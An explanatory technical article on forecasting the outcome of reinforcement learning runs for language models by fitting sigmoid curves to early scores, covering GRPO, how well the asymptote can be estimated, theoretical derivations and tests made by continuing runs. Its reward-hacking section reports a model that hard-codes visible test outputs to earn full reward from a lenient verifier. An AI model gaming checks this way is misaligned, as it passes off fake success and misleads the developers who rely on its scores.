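# Predicting full reinforcement learning runs from early compute with sigmoid fits

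## What is fitted and what it is meant to predict

Developers train large language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training program adjusts it based on its scores. Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning and coding comes from reinforcement learning, but this stage is expensive, and published work long offered no accepted way to predict from the start of a run how it would end. Since 2025, a simple method for doing this has spread. The developer measures the model's score at intervals early in a run, fits an S-shaped curve to these scores as a function of compute, and extends the curve to predict scores for the rest of the run.

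### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

The method applies mainly to problems whose answers a program can check. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, for instance 48 mathematics problems. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete answers, or rollouts, to each prompt, often 16. A program called the verifier then gives each rollout a reward. For mathematics it compares the final answer with a stored solution, and for code it runs unit tests. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which made the S-shaped fit prominent, uses a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. An update then changes the policy's parameters to make well-rewarded rollouts more probable, and the next step samples from the updated policy.

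A recipe here means the full set of training choices, including the starting model, the loss, the order of the data and the limit on answer length. Many current recipes descend from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO weights each answer by subtracting the mean reward of all answers to the same prompt from its reward, then dividing by their standard deviation. If correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, and 4 of 16 are correct, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87. Each correct answer then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update pushes the model towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, with a cap on how much any single token can contribute. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, because the model always or never solves the problem, every weight is zero and the prompt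 contributes nothing to the update. This is one plausible reason for gains to slow late in a run.

### The score and the compute

A run produces two scores that are easy to confuse. The training reward is the average over the rollouts in the current batch. It needs no separate evaluation, but it varies with the prompts in the batch, and some recipes also change it by penalizing long answers or dropping problems that have become easy. The pass rate on held-out prompts is the share of sampled answers that the verifier accepts on problems kept out of training. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 prompts from a mathematics dataset of about 53,000, sampled 16 answers to each after every 100 training steps, and fitted their curves to the resulting pass rates.

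Testing on held-out prompts keeps a model from scoring well by memorising its training problems. But these prompts come from the same collection as the training problems, and the same kind of checker marks them, so a good forecast of the held-out score is not in itself a forecast of performance on an outside benchmark.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the cumulative share of a fixed set of theorems that the model has proved. This share cannot fall even if the model gets worse, so a rising, flattening curve suits it almost by construction.

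Studies also measure compute on the horizontal axis in different units. Developers pay for GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour), which include time when processors sit idle. GPU-hours also depend on the hardware and software, so a better-organised training system can make a curve steeper without the model learning any more from each answer. Counting FLOPs, the arithmetic operations performed, removes most of that dependence and ignores idle time. Training steps are the simplest unit but the hardest to compare. One step uses 768 answers in the standard setup of Khatri and colleagues and 8,192 in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Bailey and colleagues count answers generated, which is reasonable because generating them can take most of the training time. It took more than 90% in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large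 Reasoning Models* (Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025), a study of four small models.

### The curve

The equation that Khatri and colleagues fit is

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R(C) is the score after compute C. The starting score R_0 is the model's score before reinforcement learning. The asymptote A is the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, so A − R_0 is the whole gain the run could ever deliver. The midpoint C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

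More exactly, B determines how fast the ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come grows with compute. This ratio equals (C / C_mid)^B, so with B = 1.7, every doubling of compute multiplies it by about 3.2.

For their largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, the authors report A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. Assume a starting score of 0.35, a round number chosen only to complete the arithmetic. The curve then gives:

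| Compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the total gain | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% | 0.41 |
| 50,000 | 93% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 0.64 |

The first 50,000 hours raise the pass rate by about 27 percentage points and the second 50,000 by about 1.4. The curve looks like an S when the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so that each doubling of compute takes up the same width. On a linear axis, it bends upwards only briefly, near the beginning, and then flattens for the rest of the run. Some papers write the same function differently. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses a logistic function of log C, which is algebraically identical once its steepness parameter is rescaled.

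To fit the curve, Khatri and colleagues try values of A between 0.45 and 0.80 in steps of 0.005, combine each with 100 candidate midpoints, find the best B for every pair, and keep the combination with the smallest squared error. They usually discard the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems. During this period the score climbs quickly and almost linearly, and in less stable recipes it can stall or fluctuate before settling into the later pattern.

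The fit uses a sigmoid rather than the power law that researchers use for pre-training because the two curves differ at low compute. A power law here would be R = A − D / C^B, with D a constant, and the sigmoid reduces to this form far above its midpoint. At low compute, the power law falls towards minus infinity, while the sigmoid levels off at R_0. This difference has a large effect on the forecast. A power law fitted to the large run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave an asymptote of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. A sigmoid fitted to the same stretch gave 0.645, close to where the run flattened out. The power law recovered the right ceiling only from data taken late in the run, when a forecast is much less useful.

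### Why developers want the forecast

The fits are most commonly used to choose between recipes without running each one to the end. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and running every recipe as long as their largest run would have taken a quarter of that per recipe. Instead, they ran most of their final comparisons for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitted the curve to the first 8,000, and checked it against the rest.

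A fitted curve also helps with budgeting, because a developer can solve the equation for compute. With the parameters in the table, the model makes 90% of its total gain by about 40,000 GPU-hours and 99% by about 163,000. If the parameters are right, the developer can decide in advance whether that extra 9% of the gain is worth about four times as much compute.

The most interesting use of the fits is to avoid choosing a recipe that leads early but ends up behind. Khatri and colleagues trained one model with a budget of about 14,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and another with about 32,000. The shorter budget gave a midpoint (C_mid) of 2,542 GPU-hours and an asymptote (A) of 0.610, while the longer one gave a midpoint of 11,272 and an asymptote of 0.645. If both models start at a score of 0.35, the fitted curves reach 0.59 for the shorter budget and 0.48 for the longer one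 after 10,000 GPU-hours, then cross at roughly 31,000. The crossing point depends on the assumed starting score, but the order of the asymptotes does not. The gap of 0.035 between the asymptotes is also larger than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues allow for chance differences between repeated runs. They therefore advise looking first for choices that raise A, and only then for choices that improve B or C_mid.

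### How the practice spread

Efforts to predict reinforcement learning runs from early compute follow the example of pre-training. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 showed that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth power law as compute grows, and developers came to rely on small runs to plan large ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated games, says that such laws make it possible to predict a large run's performance, its best settings and the best division of its resources from small experiments. It adds that reinforcement learning still lacked a comparable principle.

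In July 2025, Nimmaturi and colleagues published an early attempt at such fits for language models, with the aim of early stopping. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, each on a single GPU, and all four showed a slow start, a steep rise between about 10% and 20% of the run, and a plateau. Their sigmoid is a function of the fraction of the run completed rather than the logarithm of compute, so it assumes a fixed total length. The formula describes when learning happens better than how much, because its sigmoid term can add at most 0.401 to the reward, while a separate term for model size adds 20 to the reward of an 8-billion-parameter model at every step.

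Khatri and colleagues followed in October 2025, using far more compute and checking their forecasts by training further. The paper appeared the next year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, where the proceedings list it under Devvrit, Madaan and colleagues (2026). A week after its initial release, Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, wrote in Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) that leading laboratories were already predicting learning curves and that this had been "a poorly kept secret". He added that pre-training laws help researchers choose the configuration of a run they can't meaningfully test in part beforehand, whereas the reinforcement learning curves mostly help them decide which algorithm to leave running.

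Other groups soon adopted the equation, with reservations. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits it against FLOPs, using on average the first 71% of each run's measurements and checking the fit against the rest. Some unstable runs did not follow a sigmoid, and for those the paper reports the best score reached. Bailey and colleagues use their fits to supplement long runs, not replace them, because nobody can observe a true asymptote. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, only the models with 20 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained long enough for their curves to flatten. Estimating a ceiling for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much compute per run.

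A rival to the sigmoid, the log-linear law, came into use during 2026. When Meta announced its Muse Spark model in April, it reported "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, with scores on the training data rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, this law is a straight line, which Cheng and colleagues point out approximates the middle of the sigmoid's S-shaped curve. The two can be almost indistinguishable over the fitting window, the range of compute whose measurements go into the fit. They diverge beyond it because the line has no ceiling.

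### Reward hacking

The discussion so far assumes that the verifier judges success correctly. Reward hacking, or exploitation, occurs when a model earns reward without accomplishing the intended task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an example from its coding experiments. A standard programming exercise asks for the number of ways to colour a grid of any size with three colours so that no neighbouring cells match. The model's program returns 3 for a one-by-one grid, 6 for one-by-two, 580,986 for five-by-five, and 0 for everything else. The first three answers are correct, but the program hard-codes them from the examples shown in the problem and has no method for calculating them.

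In that experiment, a program earned full reward if it passed either a thorough set of hidden tests or just the visible examples, so the grid program scored as well as a real solution would have. The loophole was deliberate, and the prompt came close to encouraging its use by asking for the most minimalist code that passed the examples. Hard-coding of this kind was rare early in training but eventually dominated. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. Other studies use a different threshold.

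A faulty verifier counts the grid program as a success, so the pass rate can follow a rising, flattening curve whether a model is learning to program or learning to exploit the verifier. We can therefore ask separately whether a sigmoid fitted to the first part of a run predicts the score that the full run will reach, and whether it gives any information about when exploitation will start.

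## What the early part of a curve can determine in theory

Once a developer has measured the starting score (R_0), the sigmoid has three unknown parameters: the asymptote (A), the midpoint (C_mid) and the exponent (B). The sigmoid's algebra partly determines how well a developer can estimate them from the first part of a run. It is hard to estimate the asymptote from a short fitting window, because curves with very different asymptotes can begin almost identically.

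### The two ends of the sigmoid

The ratio of the gain already made to the gain still to come is u = (C / C_mid)^B. The model has therefore made u / (1 + u) of its total gain, and 1 / (1 + u) remains.

Far above the midpoint, u is large and the remaining share is close to 1 / u. Putting this into the sigmoid gives

R(C) ≈ A − D / C^B, where D = (A − R_0) × C_mid^B.

This is the power law familiar from pre-training, and Khatri and colleagues derive it the same way. The approximation is already close at five times the midpoint. With B = 1.7, 6.1% of the gain remains at that point under the sigmoid and 6.5% under the power law. The asymptote, the level that the scores approach, is a separate term in this formula, so late measurements can determine it.

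Far below the midpoint, u is small and 1 + u is close to 1, which gives

R(C) − R_0 ≈ (A − R_0) × (C / C_mid)^B = k × C^B, where k = (A − R_0) / C_mid^B.

A and C_mid now appear only inside k. Accurate early measurements can determine k and B, but infinitely many pairs of asymptote and midpoint give the same k. For example, doubling the total gain and multiplying the midpoint by 2^(1/B) leaves the early curve unchanged.

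Rearranging the full sigmoid, this time without any approximation, shows where information about the asymptote enters:

1 / (R − R_0) = 1 / (k × C^B) + 1 / (A − R_0)

The asymptote contributes only the constant at the end. Early in a run, the term containing k is far larger, so small measurement errors are enough to hide the constant. The k term shrinks as compute grows and equals the constant at the midpoint.

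The same algebra explains the power law's poor forecast for the 100,000 GPU-hour run. At 5,000 GPU-hours, a power law with the sigmoid's parameters would put the score below R_0 by 2.8 times the total gain. Fitting such early points therefore requires a gentler power law with a higher ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues moved the start of the window from 1,500 to 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's asymptote dropped from 1.0 to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed the same. The late windows that gave the right ceiling, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, begin at nearly three times the midpoint.

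### Two curves with the same beginning

Two hypothetical curves both start at R_0 = 0.30 and have B = 1.7. The first has an asymptote of 0.60 and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours. The second has an asymptote of 0.90 and a midpoint of 15,034 GPU-hours, which gives it the same k as the first.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Score if A = 0.60 | Score if A = 0.90 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.306 | 0.306 | under 0.001 |
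| 2,000 | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 0.352 | 0.357 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 20,000 | 0.529 | 0.671 | 0.142 |
| 50,000 | 0.582 | 0.831 | 0.249 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours the gap is about 0.005. An evaluation on 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, the size Khatri and colleagues used, has a standard error of up to 0.004 at these pass rates from the random sampling of answers alone. Averaging over many evaluations would reduce this error, but their largest run took 7,400 steps with an evaluation every 100 steps, or roughly every 1,350 GPU-hours, so only two would have fallen between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours.

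The table also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it holds B at its true value, while in practice the fit has to estimate B as well. Suppose the 0.90 curve is the true one, and compare it with a sigmoid that has A = 0.60, B = 1.81 and a midpoint of 8,883 GPU-hours. Between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, the two never differ by more than about 0.0004, which is too little for any realistic evaluation to detect. At 50,000 GPU-hours, the true curve is at 0.83 and the other is at 0.59.

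The window therefore has to reach at least the midpoint before the fitted asymptote means much, and stopping there may not be enough. If the 0.60 curve is the true one instead, a rival with A = 0.90 and B of about 1.47 can match it exactly at 2,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours and differ by at most 0.007 in between. If the window extends to 20,000 GPU-hours, twice the midpoint, a rival with A = 0.90 that matches the true curve at both ends differs from it by 0.03 in the middle, which a handful of evaluations would reveal.

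The midpoint is itself one of the unknowns. Among the large-scale runs of Khatri and colleagues, fitted midpoints range from about 1,700 to 11,300 GPU-hours, so no fixed window suits every recipe. A window ending at 8,000 GPU-hours reaches three times the midpoint of their standard recipe, but only 0.7 times the midpoint of the version with longer answers. After fitting, a developer can check whether the midpoint lies beyond the last measurement. If it does, the data have hardly constrained the asymptote.

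Measured this way, the best-known forecasts used long windows. The window for the 100,000 GPU-hour run ended at 4.6 times the fitted midpoint. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model in the same study, it ended at 3.8 times the midpoint, where the fitted curve had already made about 90% of its gain. In the study's robustness checks, the asymptote stayed between 0.645 and 0.655 when the start of the window moved between 0 and 5,000 GPU-hours or its end was extended to 100,000. None of these windows ended before 50,000 GPU-hours, so the checks don't show whether a window that ended earlier would give a similar asymptote.

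### Deriving the sigmoid from a choice of strategies

All of this assumes that the curve is a sigmoid. Khatri and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it fitted well, and for a year nobody had derived it from the way reinforcement learning changes a model. Cheng and colleagues attempted such a derivation in October 2026, for both the sigmoid and the log-linear law.

Their model splits answering into two stages. The policy first picks a strategy from a finite library and then uses it to write an answer. For a programming problem about a list of numbers, one strategy might be to compare every pair, and another to sort the list and search it. Only some strategies are valid for a given prompt. The expected score is a sum over the valid strategies, each contributing the probability of choosing it times the probability of then answering correctly.

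Some evidence supports separating the stages. The researchers took 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions, and used a language model to group the answers by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers. Training may have created these methods, or they may have been too rare in the base model to appear in 16 answers.

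To derive a curve from the model, Cheng and colleagues add some strong assumptions. They assume that training uses a single prompt and that answer quality stops changing at some moment, so every valid strategy then leads to a correct answer with the same fixed probability. They also assume that, at that moment, strategies are equally likely within the valid and invalid groups. They measure compute from that moment rather than from the start of the run, using elapsed training time as a proxy.

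The state of the run then reduces to one number, the probability v that the model picks a valid strategy for the training prompt. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model is vanishingly small, v obeys

dv/dC = κ × [v(1 − v)]²

with κ a constant. The factor v(1 − v) appears twice for different reasons. The update compares successes with failures, so it pushes hardest when both are common. And a push of a given size changes a probability most when the probability is near one half. Progress is therefore slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end. (The equation describes plain gradient ascent on the reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn the square into a power of 1.5.)

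Training on one prompt also changes the model's behavior on similar prompts. If a benchmark prompt has overlap c with the training prompt, its log-odds of a valid strategy, log(v / (1 − v)), move c times as far as the training prompt's. The benchmark score is an average over many such prompts.

The two theorems concern a stretch of training in which v rises from a to b. Over that stretch, some choice of parameters keeps the log-sigmoid within order (b − a)² of the true benchmark score, so halving b − a cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter. The same holds for the log-linear law, R = R_0 + B_lin × log(C / C_ref), where B_lin is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which R = R_0.

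This justifies fitting either formula to a limited range of compute. However, any smooth curve departs from a straight line by an amount of order (b − a)² over a short enough stretch, so this rate of error does little to single out the sigmoid. The theorems also establish only that good parameter values exist for the whole stretch, not that a fit to its first half would find them. The same guarantee holds for a law with a ceiling and a law without one, so it cannot be evidence for the ceiling.

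### How tight the approximation is

The paper's main text gives error bounds below 1% for stretches spanning up to 30% in v, but an example in the appendix has larger ones. For a benchmark prompt with overlap c = 1, as v goes from 0.65 to 0.95, the bound is 4.90 percentage points for the log-sigmoid and 1.75 for the log-linear law. With the appendix's settings, the benchmark score rises only from 0.944 to 0.994 over this stretch, about 5.1 points, so the sigmoid's bound allows an error almost as large as the entire change. These are worst-case limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller. The log-linear law, a straight line, still has the tighter bound here, where the score is flattening.

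The differential equation also permits a direct check, because it has an exact solution:

κC = H(v) − H(p), where H(v) = (2v − 1) / (v(1 − v)) + 2 log(v / (1 − v))

and p is the starting value of v. This is not a sigmoid in log C. With p = 0.1, the value used in the appendix, one can ask what exponent a sigmoid would need in order to follow the solution on the training prompt. Between 25% and 50% of the total gain it needs B of about 3.4, between 50% and 75% about 3.7, between 75% and 90% about 2.8, and between 90% and 99% about 1.5. Now take a sigmoid that passes through the 25% and 75% points and has exactly the right ceiling. It reaches 99% of the gain at about 3.6 times the midpoint. The model it approximates takes 9.4 times. So even in the idealised setting that motivates the formula, extrapolating a good fit to the middle of the run gives the final approach far too steep a shape.

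### What the fitted asymptote stands for

In the proof for the log-sigmoid, A is the benchmark score of a model that always picks a strategy suited to the training prompt and executes it exactly as well as it did when answer quality froze. The score can exceed A without contradicting the theorem if the model keeps improving at execution or finds a strategy outside the library. Cheng and colleagues note that A need not equal even the limit that the reward approaches in their own model, and that fitted asymptotes do not establish long-run ceilings.

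Their experiments show how uncertain the estimate can be. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on mathematics problems, trained another copy on the same problems plus some coding, and fitted both formulas to the scores on five benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mathematics run rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. The best-fitting sigmoid for this rise has an asymptote of 1.000, the highest value the search allowed, and a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. Measured in training steps, the midpoint is about 20,000, a hundred times the length of the window. The researchers call it "weakly identified". This is an example of the early limit in real data, where the fit determines k and B but not the asymptote.

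For the run with added coding problems, the LiveCodeBench asymptote A is 0.485 with compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute in steps, although both fits use the same scores. The logarithm of GPU-hours was nearly a linear function of the logarithm of steps in these runs, so switching units should have changed B and C_mid but barely changed A. On the other four benchmarks, A changed by at most 0.03, as expected.

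Scores from the middle of the curve, where it looks straight against log C, determine the product of the total gain A − R_0 and the exponent B, but not the two separately. The slope of the sigmoid against log C is (A − R_0) × B × q(1 − q), where q is the share of the gain already made, and at the midpoint this equals (A − R_0) × B / 4. A higher ceiling with a lower exponent produces the same line, and only the bending at either end of the straight stretch can distinguish the two cases.

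### GRPO as a damped oscillator

A different derivation, in *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026), starts from the optimiser. It treats the expected reward like a weight on a spring, moving through a thick liquid towards its resting place. The paper's central assumption, called a mean-field assumption, is that a single number, the expected reward, summarises the whole policy, so the reward's current level is enough to determine where it heads next. The paper also assumes that the reward approaches one stable level. The mean-field assumption holds exactly for very simple policies, which store a separate preference for each possible answer, and only approximately for neural networks.

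Let e be the distance between the expected reward and its final level. The model is then

M × e'' + F × e' + K × e = noise

where e' and e'' are the rate of change of e and the rate of change of that rate. The stiffness K describes how strongly training pulls the reward towards its final level. The mass M comes mainly from the optimiser's momentum, its habit of carrying part of each update over into the next. Rollouts from a slightly outdated copy of the policy add to the mass and reduce the friction F. The number of answers per prompt affects only the noise, whose variance falls in proportion to that number.

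With heavy friction, the solution is exponential saturation:

R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R_0) × e^(−λt)

where t counts training steps, R_∞ is the final reward and λ = K / F. This curve is steepest at the very start. To get a slow beginning, Ghosh and colleagues keep the mass and set the friction at the lowest level that avoids oscillation, known as critical damping:

R(t) = R_∞ − (R_∞ − R_0) × (1 + ωt) × e^(−ωt)

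The rate ω is the square root of K / M. This curve starts flat, is steepest at t = 1/ω, when it has made 26% of its gain, and then levels off.

To test it, the researchers trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, with 4 or 16 answers per prompt, and averaged each setting over two runs. The critically damped curve fitted the training reward with an R² (the share of the variation in the scores that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.91 in every case. For held-out reward, the fits had R² between 0.92 and 0.98 with 16 answers per prompt, but most had R² between about 0.55 and 0.69 with 4. The researchers attributed the lower values to having too few evaluations.

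These fits use the whole run and leave R_0, R_∞ and ω free, so they test the shape of the curve more than the physical mechanism behind it. The mechanism also predicts when the curve should be steepest, which the fits don't check. At critical damping with no outdated rollouts, the formulas for M and F put the steepest point at (1 + μ) / (1 − μ) steps, where μ is the momentum coefficient, or 19 steps for the common setting μ = 0.9. A slow start lasting hundreds of steps would need another explanation, such as a model that rarely solves the problems at first. According to the paper, its own runs should also have heavy friction because the learning rate is low, and in that regime the slow start should be brief.

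The final reward and the rate are also hard to separate from early data in the oscillator model. For small t, the exponential gives a gain of about (R_∞ − R_0) × λ × t, and the critically damped curve gives about (R_∞ − R_0) × ω² × t² / 2. In both, the final reward appears only in a product with the rate. Ghosh and colleagues say that their equation describes the approach to the final level rather than the whole course of training, and that the stiffness has to come from measurements of the run.

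### Why several formulas fit the same scores

Nimmaturi and colleagues provide the plainest example of why a close fit is weak evidence for a particular formula. They describe their four reward curves as exponential saturation, but the equations in the paper have other forms. One is a power law in which the remaining share of the gain equals N^(−0.3) at step N. Another is the S-curve described earlier, centred at 10% of the run. The power law reaches half of the total gain by step 10, however long the run, while the S-curve makes the middle 80% of its rise between about 4.5% and 15.5% of the run (steps 45 to 155 of a 1,000-step run). The researchers nevertheless find that both fit the data closely, especially on the plateau, where any curve that levels off at the right height will fit. The power law also could not be used to forecast, since it takes the highest reward observed in the run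 as an input.

*Predictable GRPO* attributes an explicit exponential formula to another 2026 paper led by Ghosh. In that formula, the time a model needs grows with its number of parameters to the power 0.3.

The next table compares four of the formulas, all scaled to reach half of the total gain at the same compute. The straight line is the tangent to the sigmoid at the midpoint, and its percentages are relative to the sigmoid's total gain.

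| Compute relative to the midpoint | Sigmoid, B = 1.7 | Exponential | Critically damped | Straight line in log C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% | 85% | 79% |
| 5 | 94% | 97% | 99.8% | 118% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.9% | 100% | 148% |

Between half and twice the midpoint, the formulas differ by at most 10% of the total gain. If that gain is 0.30, the pass rates differ by at most 0.03, and in practice fitting each formula's ceiling and rate to the data would shrink the gap further. Beyond the midpoint, the formulas differ mainly in how they assume the remaining gain shrinks. Each additional fixed amount of compute removes the same fraction of it under the exponential, while under the sigmoid, well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute does. Going from 90% to 99% of the gain thus requires twice the compute under the exponential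 and about four times under the sigmoid with B = 1.7.

R² is a poor guide to which tail is right. It compares a curve's errors with the total variation of the scores in the window, and when scores mostly rise, nearly any rising curve with two or three adjustable parameters accounts for most of that variation. In the ten fits by Cheng and colleagues against GPU-hours (two runs, five benchmarks), the sigmoid's R² and the straight line's differ by at most 0.036, and the line's is higher in three. In the earlier illustration, the sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.60 fits the one with a ceiling of 0.90 with an R² above 0.999 between 1,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, yet its forecast for 50,000 GPU-hours is 0.24 too low.

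Noise makes the comparison even harder, because it limits the R² that even the true curve could achieve. If two formulas both have an R² of 0.95, their errors may be almost entirely noise, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. Scores from beyond the window can distinguish them. When Cheng and colleagues trained further, the better formula depended on the training data and the benchmark.

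## Forecasts tested by continuing the run

A developer can test a forecast by fitting the curve partway through a run, training further without refitting, and comparing the later scores with the extended curve. In published tests on held-out mathematics problems, the forecasts have mostly been accurate. But many of these tests began when the score had little further to rise, so several different formulas would have been close, as would a prediction of no change.

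### The longest continued runs

Khatri and colleagues ran the two largest tests. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted the sigmoid to the scores from the first 50,000. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its specialised sub-networks. For this model they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000. The later scores in both runs lie close to the extended curve. Both runs remained stable for more than 7,000 training steps. Their 16,000 GPU-hour comparisons included three repeats of the standard recipe and variants that each changed one component. In these runs, curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours also matched the later scores.

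All of these fits used the grid search described earlier. Changing the starting values for the exponent (B) gave identical results. The grid limits the asymptote (A) to at most 0.80, which made no difference to these runs because their estimates fall well below that. In another run, though, the limit could hide a poorly determined asymptote. If the best fit had an asymptote of 1.0, the search would return 0.80, which looks far more reasonable.

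The published parameters also show how difficult the forecasts were. The next table gives the share of its total gain that each model had made when the fitting window closed and when the test ended, calculated from the sigmoid with these parameters. The last column gives the largest rise in pass rate that the forecast could have contained, assuming a starting score of zero.

| Run | Window closed (GPU-hours) | Test ended (GPU-hours) | Gain made when window closed | Gain made when test ended | Largest possible forecast rise |
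|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93.0% | 97.7% | 0.03 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 89.9% | 98.0% | 0.06 |
| Standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90.0% | 97.2% | 0.04 |

With a more realistic starting score of 0.35, the predicted rises are 0.014, 0.029 and 0.019. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, a developer who predicted no change after the halfway point would have been wrong by only 0.014, which is less than the 0.02 that Khatri and colleagues allow for chance differences in the asymptote.

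If the published sigmoid is exactly right, again with a starting score of 0.35, other formulas fitted to its values up to 50,000 GPU-hours predict scores that are too high at 100,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gives 0.64 there, while a straight line in the logarithm of compute gives about 0.70 and a power law with a ceiling of 1.0 gives about 0.68. Both errors are large enough that the continued run could rule out these formulas.

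In the same calculation, the power law fitted to the later window, with a ceiling of 0.74, gives about 0.66, only 0.02 above the sigmoid. So even 50,000 more GPU-hours provide weak evidence about whether the ceiling is 0.645 or 0.74. The run is a good test of the predicted score at 100,000 GPU-hours but a much poorer test of the asymptote, which a developer would need to forecast the score at a million GPU-hours.

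The long runs of the 8-billion-parameter model and Scout finished without a late collapse, which shows that this recipe kept its gains. The arithmetic can't establish that, because a score that has nearly flattened can still fall. Some recipes in the same study became unstable within several thousand GPU-hours. A developer deciding whether to double the length of a run wants to know about that risk as much as about the last percentage point.

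### How large an error chance can explain

The margin of 0.02 comes from the three runs of the standard recipe. Their fitted asymptotes varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and the researchers rounded this up to 0.02. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread, and all three used the same model and data.

Another set of repeated runs suggests that the spread depends on the model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained each of their main configurations three times and measured test loss, their term for the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model gets wrong. The standard deviation between repeats was between 0.006 and 0.015 for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, it was 0.042, which is larger than the total rise in any forecast in the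 table above would be if the starting score were 0.35.

An error margin on A is also not an error margin on a forecast, because the three parameters can compensate for one another. Two fits with different asymptotes may predict nearly the same final score, and fits that share an asymptote may still differ earlier in the run. Khatri and colleagues say they couldn't easily estimate a margin for B, because recipes with different asymptotes can have different margins. When they compare two recipes whose asymptotes are within 0.02 of each other, they set both asymptotes to the average, refit the curves and compare the exponents.

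The 100,000 GPU-hour run gives a small example of parameters compensating for each other. Fitting the entire run instead of the first half raised A from 0.645 to 0.655 and lowered B from 1.70 to 1.56, giving a slightly higher ceiling and a slower approach to it. The change in A is within the margin, so it may be chance. However, the strategy model of Cheng and colleagues predicts a change in this direction, because its curve finishes more slowly than a sigmoid fitted to the middle of that curve.

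### Choosing between recipes

A forecast that misses the final score by a point can still lead to the right choice of recipe if it ranks the candidates correctly. Forecasts have a more mixed record on ranking.

Khatri and colleagues compared training choices in two stages. First they changed one component of a basic recipe at a time, in runs that mostly lasted 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Then they combined the best choices and did leave-one-out runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, each without one of the components.

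The two stages gave different results for what affects the asymptote, A. In the first, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, and changing the loss function from DAPO to CISPO also raised it by a large margin. In the leave-one-out runs, reversing either choice left A within 0.02 of the full recipe and mainly changed the speed of learning. With a shared asymptote, the exponent B was 2.01 for the full recipe, which corresponds to making 90% of the gain at 3.0 times the midpoint. For the version with the DAPO loss, B was 1.77, which corresponds to 3.5 times the midpoint.

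The researchers attribute this to overlap between the components, so that the rest of the recipe makes up for the one that is missing. They give some evidence for this. The precision fix helped Scout even within the full recipe, and it brings large gains with GRPO-style losses, where it reduces numerical errors. But the short length of the runs may also have contributed. At 4,000 GPU-hours, a model following the standard recipe's curve has made only about 70% of its gain, and the basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500. Asymptotes estimated from such short runs are much less certain than those from runs four times as long. A developer ranking recipes by the first-stage estimates would have expected differences in final performance that mostly did not appear in the longer runs.

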